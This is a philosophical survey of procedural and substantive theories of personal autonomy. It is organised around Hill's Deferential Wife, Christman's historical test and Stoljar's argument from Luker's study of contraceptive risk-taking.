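# Procedural and Substantive Accounts of Autonomy and the Choice to Be Subordinate

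## Autonomy, deference and the cases in dispute

Personal autonomy is self-government. Most philosophers now call a person autonomous when she acts on motives and values that are her own. It is hard to specify what makes a motive someone's own, especially when she willingly lives in deference to another, letting that person's wishes or judgement settle what she does. Some philosophers hold that such a person can govern herself as fully as anyone, provided that she formed her wish to defer, or now endorses it, in the right way. Others hold that she also needs certain attitudes towards herself, such as self-respect. Still others hold that nobody can govern herself by acting on a wish to be ruled. Feminist philosophers have done much of the work on this question because societies have so often brought women up to defer.

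### Self-government and its neighbours

For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes personal autonomy more broadly, as something a person can have or lack with respect to any aspect of her life, moral or not. Christman sorts the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions cover a person's relation to her desires, often her capacity to reflect on and endorse them. A deferential person may reason well, so the dispute about her autonomy is largely about authenticity.

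Autonomy can be local, belonging to a single preference or choice, or global, belonging to a person's life as a whole. Christman gives the example of an addicted smoker who runs her own life in general but has no control over this one habit. The reverse also seems possible, since someone might autonomously choose a life in which she will afterwards decide very little.

Freedom of action concerns whether a person can do what she wants, without constraint and with adequate means, whereas autonomy concerns the wants themselves. A prisoner who longs to go home has a desire of her own but cannot act on it. A man who acts on a desire that a hypnotist planted in him has freedom of action, but the desire is not his own.

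Autonomy is also different from welfare. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund observe in *Personal Autonomy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) that governing oneself does not guarantee more options in the future or the opportunities one most wants. People can govern themselves badly. So someone can live contentedly in service without being autonomous, and an autonomous person can be miserable.

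The relation between autonomy and moral responsibility is more contested. Buss and Westlund allow that a person who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself, so she can do wrong autonomously and not be to blame. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), thinks that every autonomous agent is morally responsible, but that someone can be responsible, and so a fitting target for gratitude or resentment, without listening to her own voice in the way autonomy requires. Oshana (2002), in *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, suggests that people conflate the two because responsibility for an act does seem closely tied to acting autonomously on that occasion, and it is easy to move from that to the autonomy of the person. These positions are not all compatible, but on any of them, knowing whether someone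 is autonomous is not enough to settle whether she deserves blame.

### The Deferential Wife

Much of the debate concerns one fictional woman. The philosopher Thomas E. Hill Jr. introduced her in *Servility and self-respect*, a paper published in The Monist's *Women's Liberation* issue in 1973 and reprinted in a book of his essays in 1991. Hill (1991) asked whether servility, treating oneself as counting for less than others, can be as much a vice as arrogance, given that the servile person seems to sacrifice only her own interests. His answer, as Hill (2012) recalls in *Self-respect reconsidered*, was that she may fail to appreciate her equal basic rights. Later writers used Hill's character to ask a different question, whether she is autonomous.

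The wife in Hill's example buys clothes to suit her husband's taste, entertains the guests he chooses, and has sex when he is in the mood. She willingly moves to a new city when he finds a more attractive job there, and gives no real weight to her own friendships or her liking for the old place. He does not give way to her in other matters in return. For the most part she does not form interests, values or ideals of her own, and she ranks any she does form below his. She loves him, but Hill adds that love does not fully explain what she does. She is happy, but she does not defer in order to be happy.

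She has also heard the case against her way of life. In the fuller text that Daventry (2020) quotes in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, the wife agrees with the women's movement that women are the equals of men in mind and body, and perhaps their superiors. But she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and much of her happiness comes from thinking that she fills this role well. She says that nobody is trampling on her rights and that she is "quite glad, and proud" to serve.

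Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* sets out some artificial assumptions that the case needs to work as a test. The wife does not defer because she fears violence or a divorce that would ruin her, or because every other life open to her is worse. Garnett concedes that this is unrealistic, since probably most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships do so because social norms have left them nothing better. But a woman who grudgingly defers for the sake of material security is in much the same position as someone who hands her purse to a mugger. The problem is her options, and there may be nothing wrong with her values. The wife in Hill's case would go on deferring even if her options improved. If she is oppressed, the oppression must lie in her values, either in their content or in how she acquired them. Philosophers call this internalised oppression.

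Westlund, quoted in Natalie Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, finds Hill's deferential wife remarkable partly because she appears "so unambivalent about her subservient role". A wife who served while suppressing a wish to stop would be an easier case, because one could treat that wish as what she really wanted, but Hill's example includes no such wish.

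His sketch omits her upbringing, whether she ever seriously considered another kind of life, and how much power her husband has. Deference and servility concern how she acts and regards herself, but subordination means having less power or standing than someone else, whatever one feels about it. Whether she is subordinate therefore depends partly on what her husband could do if she stopped deferring. Garnett supposes that he may have no legal or social means of coercing her. Readers who fill in these details differently may be judging different cases.

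Philosophers disagree about the wife's autonomy even on the details Hill does give. Susan Babbitt argues that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. Daventry notes that others readily call her fully autonomous so long as, for example, she can reflect on herself or does not feel alienated from her desire to serve. In *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010), Anita Superson takes up the separate question of whether the wife is to blame for her servility, and rejects two of the main arguments for excusing her.

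### The fox and the grapes

Another worry about willing subordination comes from the theory of rational choice. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox as the model of an adaptive preference, a preference that has shifted to fit the options a person has. Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition, points out that the fable does not quite fit, because the fox comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour, whereas in a clearer case he would simply stop wanting them. For Elster, it matters that a blind process changes the preference without the fox's awareness, unlike when someone deliberately plans their own character.

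Elster's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016), uses the fox to criticize utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox is no worse off if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would not get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

Feminist writers recognised the pattern in lives under oppression, and some extended it to other cases. Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something a woman has to put up with. Lifelong habit may have shaped her attitude, whereas a sudden disappointment changes the fox's. Ann Cudd uses the term "deformed desires" for cases where oppression makes people want the things that keep them oppressed.

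The Deferential Wife may or may not be like the fox. Nothing in Hill's sketch suggests, for instance, that she once wanted a career and stopped wanting it when it became unattainable. Some women who accept restrictive practices are plainly not like the fox. Uma Narayan writes about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. If these women have adapted to their circumstances, they have done so knowingly, since they acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty that the veil signifies and the superior standing they believe it gives them among Muslim women.

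### How the dispute arose

The theories that these cases challenge were developed for other purposes. In the early 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed similar accounts of acting freely. Frankfurt was concerned with moral responsibility, as Fischer notes, and Dworkin with autonomy. Both distinguished levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. On these accounts, a smoker acts freely if she is happy for her craving to move her to smoke, but not if she smokes while wishing that it did not.

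According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the aim was to work out which decisions deserve protection. A decision that expresses a person's considered commitments deserves it even if other people would have chosen differently, while a lapse of will may not. On Frankfurt's version, it does not matter where the higher-order desire came from. The Deferential Wife wants to serve her husband, and by every sign she wants that desire to move her, so she counts as autonomous on this version.

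Many feminists were suspicious of autonomy itself. From the 1980s on, they objected that philosophers had based the ideal on men's lives and pictured the autonomous person as a self-made man who needs nobody. In 1982, the psychologist Carol Gilligan made a related complaint about Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which treats more independent people as more mature. Gilligan argued that the theory described how boys and men develop, and that women's sense of who they are depends at least as much on closeness to others as on separation from them.

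But if independence is only a masculine prejudice and attachment is what matters, it is difficult to say what is wrong with a life like the Deferential Wife's, which has plenty of attachment. Feminist philosophers therefore redefined autonomy as relational autonomy, on which autonomous people are socially embedded and may depend on, and care for, one another. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, treat *Relational Autonomy*, the collection that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited in 2000, as the landmark work, and report that by 2014 philosophers seldom suggested that autonomy requires self-sufficiency. Some feminists still have doubts about relational autonomy. Nancy Hirschmann argues in Veltman and Piper's volume that sexist child-rearing itself gives girls identities centred on care and empathy, at the expense of an independent self.

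### Three families of account

Mackenzie and Stoljar's introduction to the 2000 collection also set out the classification that later writers use. On a procedural account, a preference is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way. Frankfurt's theory is the best-known example. Most procedural accounts are content-neutral, meaning they place no limit on what an autonomous person may want.

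Substantive accounts build values into the test for autonomy. A weakly substantive account requires some value-laden attitude or ability but does not directly forbid any preference. Trudy Govier's account, for example, makes autonomy depend on attitudes such as self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. On such an account, whether the wife is autonomous may depend on whether she takes pride in herself or only in her usefulness to a man she thinks matters more than she does.

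On a strongly substantive account, such as Stoljar's own, some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. In Daventry's summary, the wife lacks autonomy insofar as she acts on false norms of womanhood, which tie a woman's worth to her ability to please men. A preference that rests on such a norm cannot be autonomous, even if she reflects on it and endorses it.

Some writers require less for autonomy than any of these accounts. Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not literally coerced. Nearly every woman in the disputed cases meets this standard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar grants that such a minimal standard may suit the relations between citizens and the state, but objects that it overlooks the subtler effects of gender norms on a person's agency.

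A separate distinction concerns the role of other people. On a causally relational view, relationships help produce or stunt autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky, for example, says that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones are what enable people to become autonomous. On a constitutively relational view, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over the choices that direct her life, so a slave lacks autonomy whatever she thinks of her condition. Suppose two wives have the same psychology and the same past, but only one has a husband who could overrule her. On a purely causal view they are equally autonomous, but on Oshana's view they may not be.

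Garnett argues that the wife's case poses a dilemma for procedural and strongly substantive theorists. If self-government means government by the self, her deference can belong to her deepest self. She may value it and think it justified, and she may have acquired it through her upbringing, as other people acquire their basic values. Human psychology is too plastic for any general limit on what a person's deepest self can contain. A theorist can avoid this result by ruling out deferential values directly, but then has to explain why having the wrong values is a failure of *self-government* rather than some other kind of failure. Autonomy and tracking what is truly valuable are both good, but it takes further argument to show that they are the same good.

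### What hangs on the verdict

Whether someone counts as autonomous matters because other judgements depend on it. Christman points out that autonomy is linked to responsibility and equal political standing, and that it protects people against paternalism. People who lack it, as young children do, invite care and perhaps pity. He therefore distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being independent and able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few people or none may reach. Denying the Deferential Wife basic autonomy is far more serious than telling her that she falls short of the ideal, which is no great insult.

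Marilyn Friedman argues that content-neutral accounts are preferable when the arguments are otherwise about equal, because too demanding a standard will lead people to see more of those around them as failures at personhood and to respect fewer of them. Daventry disputes the inference, but many defenders of content-neutral accounts share the concern.

Critics of subordination also need the concept. They object to an oppressive upbringing partly because it can leave people living by values shaped by other people's interests. Anyone who calls the wife fully autonomous because she is at peace with herself can no longer make that objection in her case. Diana Meyers, whom Veltman and Piper quote, warns that a purely procedural theorist may overlook the possibility that a "smoothly-functioning self" needs a drastic overhaul. She is equally wary of value-laden theories, which can stigmatise women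 as victims and leave out the agency they exercise under oppression. She wants an account that includes both the damage oppression does to women's autonomy and the autonomy they have won in spite of it.

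## Procedural tests: reflection, endorsement and personal history

Procedural theorists broadly agree on what self-government involves. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, an autonomous person can examine her basic wants and values, change them where she sees reason to, and act on those she still endorses. Theorists disagree about how much reflection she needs, whether she must actually have reflected, and whether the origin of her desires matters. Harry Frankfurt, Marilyn Friedman, Diana Meyers and John Christman each propose a test. Hill's Deferential Wife can pass all four, though some of the results depend on details of her life that Hill left out.

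### Why the tests leave content out

The wife can pass a content-neutral test, which may make people who think she leads a bad life distrust it. Defenders of content-neutrality accept that she passes because the same test has to cover everyone else. A content-neutral test also removes the bias towards the self-made man that had made feminists distrust autonomy. As Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a wish for marriage and mutual dependence can be as autonomous as a wish to live alone, and a woman can autonomously keep the religion of her birth or leave it. Race, class and gender all influence what people want, so a test that favoured particular wants would tend to favour particular groups. Meyers warns against theories that "homogenize" agents in this way.

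Another argument is that ruling oneself is conceptually different from being right. We often say that a friend's decision to marry someone was her own and that it was a mistake, which would be a contradiction if only good choices could be autonomous. Some philosophers call the ability to recognise what is true and good "orthonomy", to distinguish it from autonomy. The distinction also protects people from interference, because a relative or official who thinks a woman has chosen badly cannot conclude from that alone that the choice was not hers.

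Christman adds a political argument. Citizens of a democracy disagree about hierarchical marriages and religious obedience, and he thinks they should settle the matter in a debate that includes the people who live that way. In his view, only autonomous people can be full participants, so a definition that made obedient wives non-autonomous would keep them from participating fully. The philosopher Paul Benson replies that Christman ties autonomy too closely to political standing, since a woman may fail to act autonomously in her marriage and still have every right to vote and be heard. Benson seems right, but his reply does not affect the argument that self-rule differs from being right.

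However, if gendered upbringing leads women to take part willingly in sexist practices, as Martin (2024) notes, then on a content-neutral account their willingness may seem to put those practices beyond criticism. A procedural theorist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to find fault with how women became willing.

### Wholehearted identification

Frankfurt looks for the fault in the structure of a person's will. On his mature view, set out in 1988, a person needs a second-order volition and must also identify wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her. He needed wholeheartedness partly to stop a regress. If a desire becomes mine only when I endorse it through a higher-order desire, then that higher-order desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on. A wholehearted person has no remaining doubt for a further endorsement to settle. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, points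 out that Frankfurt used his strongest language about wholeheartedness to answer this problem, not to describe how people ordinarily exercise their autonomy.

The Deferential Wife, who has no competing wish, does very well on this test. Many people we would call autonomous do worse, such as a woman who loves her family but is not wholehearted because she half resents organising everyone's life. Stoljar notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who face several kinds of oppression at once, such as racism and sexism, may have conflicting preferences, and that Meyers therefore looks for an account of the authentic self that allows for such conflict. Conversely, Westlund argues in *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* that extreme self-abnegating deference is a pathology of individual agency, and that defenders of views like Frankfurt's generally do not recognise it as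 one.

The word "identify" is also ambiguous. Christman's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acknowledging a desire as part of oneself from approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak a test, since an addict can admit that his craving is part of him. Approval seems too strong, since a man's short temper may be authentically his even though he dislikes it. The ambiguity doesn't affect the wife's case, because she both acknowledges her wish to serve and approves of it.

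Manipulation is a more serious problem for Frankfurt. If a hypnotist plants a single desire, Frankfurt can say that the victim does not want to act on it, or would not if he thought about it. But suppose the hypnotist makes a woman who had other plans for her life want to serve her husband, want that desire to move her, and feel no ambivalence about either. Her will now has the same structure as the Deferential Wife's, so by Frankfurt's test either both women are autonomous or neither is. Most people find it hard to believe that the hypnotised woman governs herself. If she does not, and the two women are alike in their present psychology, then autonomy must depend on something else, and the obvious candidate is how each woman came to have her desires.

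As a safeguard, Gerald Dworkin's version of the theory requires a person's reflection to be procedurally independent, which means roughly that other people have not manipulated it. The hypnotised woman fails this condition. Dworkin does not require substantive independence, which would mean forming one's desires and plans free of constraint by others. A woman who thinks the matter through for herself and decides to do whatever her husband says can therefore still be autonomous on his account.

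The verdict on the wife therefore depends on her upbringing. If her parents ridiculed her whenever she expressed a preference, perhaps she cannot reflect independently about whether to defer. But if they raised her kindly in a tradition they believed in, as many parents do, it is hard to say why her reflection is any less independent than other people's. Sarah Buss objects that "procedural independence" only names the thing that needs explaining. Theorists can list examples of interference, such as brainwashing, but a list does not explain why these undermine self-government when an ordinary upbringing does not. Several critics, including Friedman, have added that oppression can distort a person's reflective judgements as easily as her everyday desires.

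### Reflective endorsement by degrees

Friedman nevertheless keeps reflection at the centre of her own account, published in 2003. A choice is autonomous if it accords with a want or value that the person has reaffirmed on reflection and that matters to her. She must also have significant alternatives and be able to act on her concerns despite some obstacles. Almost any reaffirmation is enough for minimal autonomy. It need not be conscious, and a person can reaffirm a want or value through emotion or imagination just as well as through argument. Friedman thus answers critics who say that philosophers picture the autonomous person as a cold calculator.

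Friedman's hard case is a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman concedes that a woman's reflections under coercion are less likely to show what she really cares about, but thinks the woman could still know her deeper concerns and act on them. If her beliefs about marriage are among those concerns, her preference to stay is autonomous, even if it puts her future autonomy at risk.

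The Deferential Wife is an easier case, since Hill mentions no violence. The wife has heard the arguments of the women's movement and reaffirmed her own view in reply. Hill does not say whether she could support herself, so it is less clear whether she has significant alternatives. If she could support herself, she passes Friedman's test. Her one deep commitment leads her to let her husband settle most other things, but it is enough for Friedman that she has endorsed that commitment.

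By passing the test, the wife only meets the threshold for autonomy. Friedman thinks autonomy comes in degrees above that threshold, partly because people reflect with more or less sophistication, depending on their education and upbringing. That seems reasonable. But she also thinks a woman who rejects "autonomy-devaluing norms" is more autonomous than one who lives by them, however deeply committed the second woman is. On this view, the wife is autonomous in her wish to serve, but she would be more autonomous if she rejected the role.

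Benson objects to this ranking. Autonomy plays a larger part in the life of someone who values it, but that doesn't mean she governs herself more fully when she acts on that value than when she acts on another. If reflective endorsement is what makes choices autonomous, two women who endorse their commitments equally well should be equally autonomous, whatever the commitments are. Meyers also thinks the ranking moves Friedman away from the neutrality she defends. The objection is a good one, because Friedman can still say that people who reflect better are more autonomous, but she has no neutral basis for rating the wife as less autonomous because of what she values.

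A theory of degrees also needs a defensible threshold, as Walsh (2023) acknowledges in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, where people's autonomy rises and falls over time. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* presents this difficulty as a dilemma. Accounts that require only minimal self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while more robust accounts exclude people who seem plainly autonomous. The paper concludes that no procedure of reflection confers autonomy, and that actions are autonomous when they flow from a person's substantive commitments. This would not obviously change the verdict on the wife, since her commitment to her family is as firm as most people's commitments.

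### Autonomy as a set of skills

Meyers gives less weight to any single act of endorsement. In a 1987 paper, she described autonomy as the difference between doing what one wants and doing what one *really* wants. She thinks the authentic self is an "evolving collocation of attributes", not a finished self hidden inside each person. It emerges as someone uses a set of skills to discover what she is like, define what she wants to be, and direct her life accordingly. Meyers calls mastery of these skills autonomy competency.

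Meyers's fullest list has seven kinds of skill. Introspection makes a person aware of her feelings, and communication lets her benefit from other people's advice and perceptions. Memory lets her draw on past experience, and imagination lets her picture other lives she might lead. She also needs to reason about the alternatives. What Meyers calls self-nurturing skills help her recover from setbacks and keep a sense that her pursuits are worthwhile. Volitional skills let her resist pressure to conform.

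A person must also use these skills to ask who she is and what matters to her. Meyers imagines a woman who devotes herself to raising perfect children by other people's standards. She may be creative, rational and tenacious, and may deserve admiration, but she does not live this life autonomously if she never considers whether it expresses her own desires, needs and values.

The Deferential Wife could fail Meyers's test even if no hypnotist had influenced her. She may run her household resourcefully but never have seriously imagined another life for herself. Hill says that she tends not to form her own interests, values and ideals, which suggests that she has not practised self-definition much. But a woman who had practised all seven skills might still choose the same life, and Meyers would then have to call her autonomous.

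Meyers thinks that upbringing often develops the skills unevenly. Western societies encourage girls to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which helps them discover what they feel but may hinder them in defining and directing themselves. The pattern is likely reversed for boys. She distinguishes episodic autonomy, the capacity to decide what to do in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, the capacity to decide major questions such as whether to become a mother or pursue a career. A girl whose family treats marriage as the only serious option may reason well about particular situations without ever considering whether to marry. Meyers holds that oppressive upbringing mainly damages programmatic autonomy, and that a person with only the episodic kind is autonomous to a degree. A judgement of degree fits the wife better than a plain yes or no, though she also defers to her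 husband's tastes in many everyday decisions.

The skills account also allows a neutral theorist to criticise a practice without condemning every woman who accepts it. In writing about female genital cutting, Meyers refuses to say that no woman complies autonomously. She recommends education programmes that exercise the relevant skills. One programme encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to empathise with women who had suffered infections and with the families of those who had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to other cultures. A participant might keep her original view, but if many changed their minds, that would be some evidence that their upbringing had left these skills undeveloped.

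Meyers's account is less clearly neutral, because she holds that people need self-respect to develop autonomy competency. Benson classifies the account as weakly substantive for this reason. Meyers once conceded the point but later withdrew the concession. She replies that a theory of autonomy can use values either to prescribe what autonomous people choose or to describe the process of choosing well. She compares the second kind of theory to the experimental method, which relies on values such as accurate data and replicable results but does not determine what scientists will find. Even rational choice theory, which people usually regard as neutral, relies on values such as consistency. Benson has accepted the distinction.

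Whether Meyers's account stays neutral depends on what she means by self-respect. She lists the ability to appreciate the overall worth of one's self-understanding and pursuits, and to carry on after a failure. The wife, who is proud of how well she fills her role, may have that ability. But Hill thought that self-respect involves appreciating one's equal basic rights. If Meyers required that, nobody could autonomously regard herself as having fewer rights than her husband. The requirement would concern only the process of choosing, but it would exclude some preferences as surely as a direct ban would, so Meyers can stay neutral only by keeping to the weaker meaning.

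### A test of personal history

Christman asks how a person came to have her desires, the question raised by the hypnotist case. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes the three conditions Christman set out in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she was paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

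This handles the case of the hypnotised woman without any hierarchy of desires. She would presumably have resisted if she had been able to watch the hypnotist replace her plans with a wish to serve. If the trance prevented her from reflecting at all, she fails the second condition. Mele notes that the original version required rationality only in reflection on how the desire developed. He reports that Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. In a footnote to his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that he had focused too narrowly on desires. People can also govern themselves, or fail to, with respect to their values and relationships.

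We can apply the test to the Deferential Wife by imagining her at fifteen, learning from her mother that a good woman puts her husband first, and understanding exactly how these lessons are shaping her. If she would have gone along with them willingly and without deceiving herself, her wish to serve is autonomous. Nothing in Hill's description suggests that she would have objected.

### The student who would not have resisted

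Benson had already seen a problem with this in 1991. He describes an eighteen-year-old college student who does excellent work, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. The usual reading is that she has absorbed the fashion industry's view that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and that oppression has deformed her desires.

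She seems to pass Christman's test, because she holds these norms so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. But the test relies on her reaction to her upbringing, and her upbringing produced that reaction. The more thorough the indoctrination, the more likely she is to pass, because she is less likely to have some other standard by which to object.

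Christman could reply that the student's training inhibited her self-reflection. But she is intelligent and reflects well in the rest of her life. She just lacks a reason to object to this norm. If Christman said that the norm inhibits reflection because it is false, he would be using its content to decide whether she is autonomous, which a content-neutral theorist cannot do.

In 2009 he revised the test, partly to avoid Benson's criticisms. The new version applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments. Quante quotes its conditions in full, and they amount to the following:

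1. She has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities that she needs to form effective intentions on the basis of the commitment.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. The test then supposes that she reflects on it at length, under a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate account of how she came to have it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
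5. Nothing would distort this imagined reflection.

Under Christman's new test, the student considers her history as the person she is today. She evaluates the norm's importance, what it implies for her and for others, and how it fits with the rest of her character. She does not have to imagine having grown up without the norm, which may be psychologically impossible. Suppose she learns how companies profit from making girls dissatisfied with their bodies. If she feels cheated and rejects their standards, she is alienated from the norm and it is not autonomously hers. If she understands all this but is not bothered and books another beauty treatment, she passes. The new test can distinguish between two students who would both have passed the old one, but it still passes the student who was most deeply trained to accept the norm.

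Christman chose non-alienation because he thought identification was too weak a requirement if it meant only acknowledging a trait, and too strong if it meant embracing the trait wholeheartedly. Ordinary people have inner conflicts and regard some of their own traits with irony. Quante objects that "alienation" is just as ambiguous. If any degree of alienation destroys autonomy, Christman's test is about as demanding as Frankfurt's. If only deep alienation does, which Quante thinks is the more charitable reading, the test is too weak, because it excludes only people who can no longer present even a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. Quante instead proposes a "default-and-challenge structure", in which a person counts as autonomous unless there is a particular reason to doubt it.

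The wording of the fourth condition also matters. As Quante quotes it, an alienated person both feels and judges that the commitment is unacceptable. In Stoljar's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either a negative judgement or a negative emotional reaction is enough. A wife might sincerely believe that she ought to serve but feel a flush of shame whenever a friend asks what she herself would like. She would pass on the first reading and might fail on the second. Hill's wife feels no such shame, so she passes on both.

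In 2014 Christman admitted that he had still not adequately explained acceptance on reflection, and he took seriously Buss's point that someone could manipulate even hypothetical reflection. He approached the problem through four people whose lives change against their will. Abby, a keen runner, loses the use of her legs in a car accident, comes to accept it, and becomes a successful writer. Bernice has a similar accident but remains bitter, drinks, and cuts herself off from her friends. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, but has to work in a brothel to pay off a debt. After paying it off, she stays, becomes a manager, and helps traffic other women. Irina, whose captors also force her into prostitution, never stops hating it or planning her escape.

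Christman expects readers to think that Abby has recovered her autonomy by adapting, whereas Kaew may have lost hers by adapting. Resistance seems to preserve Irina's autonomy but diminish Bernice's. Injustice does not explain this pattern, because Kaew and Irina are in the same unjust situation and still seem to differ. Christman explains it by what he calls reflexive self-affirmation. When someone acts as a writer, a mother or a survivor, she normally treats being that kind of person as worthwhile, which gives her further reason to continue. When this process breaks down she is alienated, and the signs are shame, embarrassment and inner conflict. Abby can affirm herself as a writer and Irina as a survivor, but Bernice cannot affirm any identity that fits the life she now leads.

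He leaves the verdict on Kaew open. He would call her autonomous if she meets the other conditions and sees herself as a resilient woman doing what she must to provide for her family, but not if she could accept her life only by thinking little of herself. Christman agrees that this makes a sense of self-worth necessary for autonomy. But he requires it only because people cannot accept themselves or act on their values without it, and he does not claim that it is objectively valuable.

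The new test may finally give the result Benson wanted for the student. She regularly feels bad about herself, so her beauty treatments may do little to affirm her. The Deferential Wife is a harder case, because serving makes her happy and proud, and that pride gives her a reason to continue. Christman says that a mother who puts her children's needs above her own does not normally have to reflect on whether it is good to be that kind of mother, and the wife could say the same about being a wife. He could deny that she is autonomous only by showing that her pride conceals a low opinion of her own worth.

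## Stoljar's argument that procedural tests let too much through

The Deferential Wife, or someone much like her, can still pass each revised procedural test. Natalie Stoljar thinks more revision will not help. She argues this in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition", her chapter in the collection she edited with Catriona Mackenzie in 2000. She starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, which she attributes to many feminists, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous".

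The word "influenced" is broad. Oppressive norms influence even a woman who campaigns against beauty contests, because she is responding to them, but Stoljar presumably does not mean her. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stoljar writes of women whom such norms *motivate* because they have internalised them. The intuition is more plausible in that form, where it concerns a woman who has made the norm her own standard and not one who goes along with it to avoid conflict.

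### Women who took chances

Stoljar's main example comes from sociology. In *Taking Chances* (1975), Kristin Luker asked why women who could easily get contraception became pregnant without meaning to and then had abortions. Her question arose from encounters in a clinic with middle-class, apparently well-adjusted patients who did not fit the usual picture of women who fail to use contraception. She interviewed such women about what they had done and why. They had not become pregnant through ignorance or a lack of skill or access to contraceptives.

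Luker concluded that the women had behaved rationally, because they had bargained with themselves over the costs and benefits of contraception and decided to take the risk. *Revisiting a contraceptive risk-taking model*, by Spies, Campo and Losch, sets out the theory as Luker stated it in 1977. A woman weighs the costs and benefits of using contraception against those of pregnancy. She also estimates her chances of conceiving and of being able to end a pregnancy by abortion.

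The interviews also contained the norms that interested Stoljar, and *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee, 2022) lists them. The norms about sex were that women should not have active sex lives, have sex before marriage, or plan for or initiate sex. The norms about fertility were that pregnancy and childbearing make a woman worthier, that only a woman who can bear children is worth marrying, and that it is normal to bargain for marriage by proving one's fertility to a man or his family.

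These norms can add drawbacks and benefits to the calculation. Suppose a woman believes that decent women do not plan for sex. She would see asking a doctor for the pill as planning for sex, so contraception has a drawback for her besides its price and side effects. If she also believes that a child would prove her worth, she will see some benefit in pregnancy. She thinks she is unlikely to conceive this month and could get an abortion if she did, so taking the risk may be the better choice given her beliefs and values. Her reasoning is sound, but some of the values it relies on come from norms that most feminists reject.

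### The argument in steps

Luker was defending the women against the charge of irrationality. Stoljar asks instead whether they were autonomous, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Preferences that rest on internalised, oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous.
2. Some of Luker's women preferred to risk pregnancy because they had internalised norms of this kind.
3. So those women's preferences were not autonomous.
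4. The same women meet all the conditions that procedural theorists place on autonomy.
5. So meeting those conditions is not enough for autonomy.
6. What the women lack is the capacity to see that the norms are false.
7. So autonomy requires normative competence, the ability to recognise the standards that apply to one's conduct and to judge by them.

The first five steps complete the case against procedural theories. Someone could accept that case and still explain the women's lack of autonomy in another way, so the last two steps need their own defence. Stoljar later described her argument as conditional, saying that if we accept the intuition, we need a substantive theory to explain it. A procedural theorist can therefore reject the intuition.

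Stoljar considers five procedural conditions: counterfactual history, coherence, endorsement, self-knowledge and the absence of inhibiting factors. A woman who skipped contraception because she believes that bearing a child would make her worthier could meet them. If she looked back on how her mother taught her this belief, she would find nothing to resist, so she meets Christman's original condition about her history. She endorses the belief when she thinks about it, and she knows herself well enough to explain to an interviewer why she took the risk. Nobody has drugged or hypnotised her, so nothing obvious inhibits her reflection.

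Luker's analysis removes most of the doubt about whether a woman who does not want to be pregnant, but does not use contraception, meets the test of coherence. A person can want to avoid an outcome and still accept some risk of it, as drivers do with accidents.

A procedural theorist might reply that an oppressive upbringing is itself an inhibiting factor. Charles (2006), in *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory*, explains why this reply is hard to defend. People internalise oppressive and harmless norms in the same way, and both kinds play the same part in their reflection. She compares reflection to cooking a stew. A cook who adds arsenic can still combine, simmer and strain everything correctly. Knowing how to cook won't tell him to leave the arsenic out; he needs to know what it does to people. Similarly, Charles thinks we can identify an oppressive norm only by looking at how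 it places people in relation to one another.

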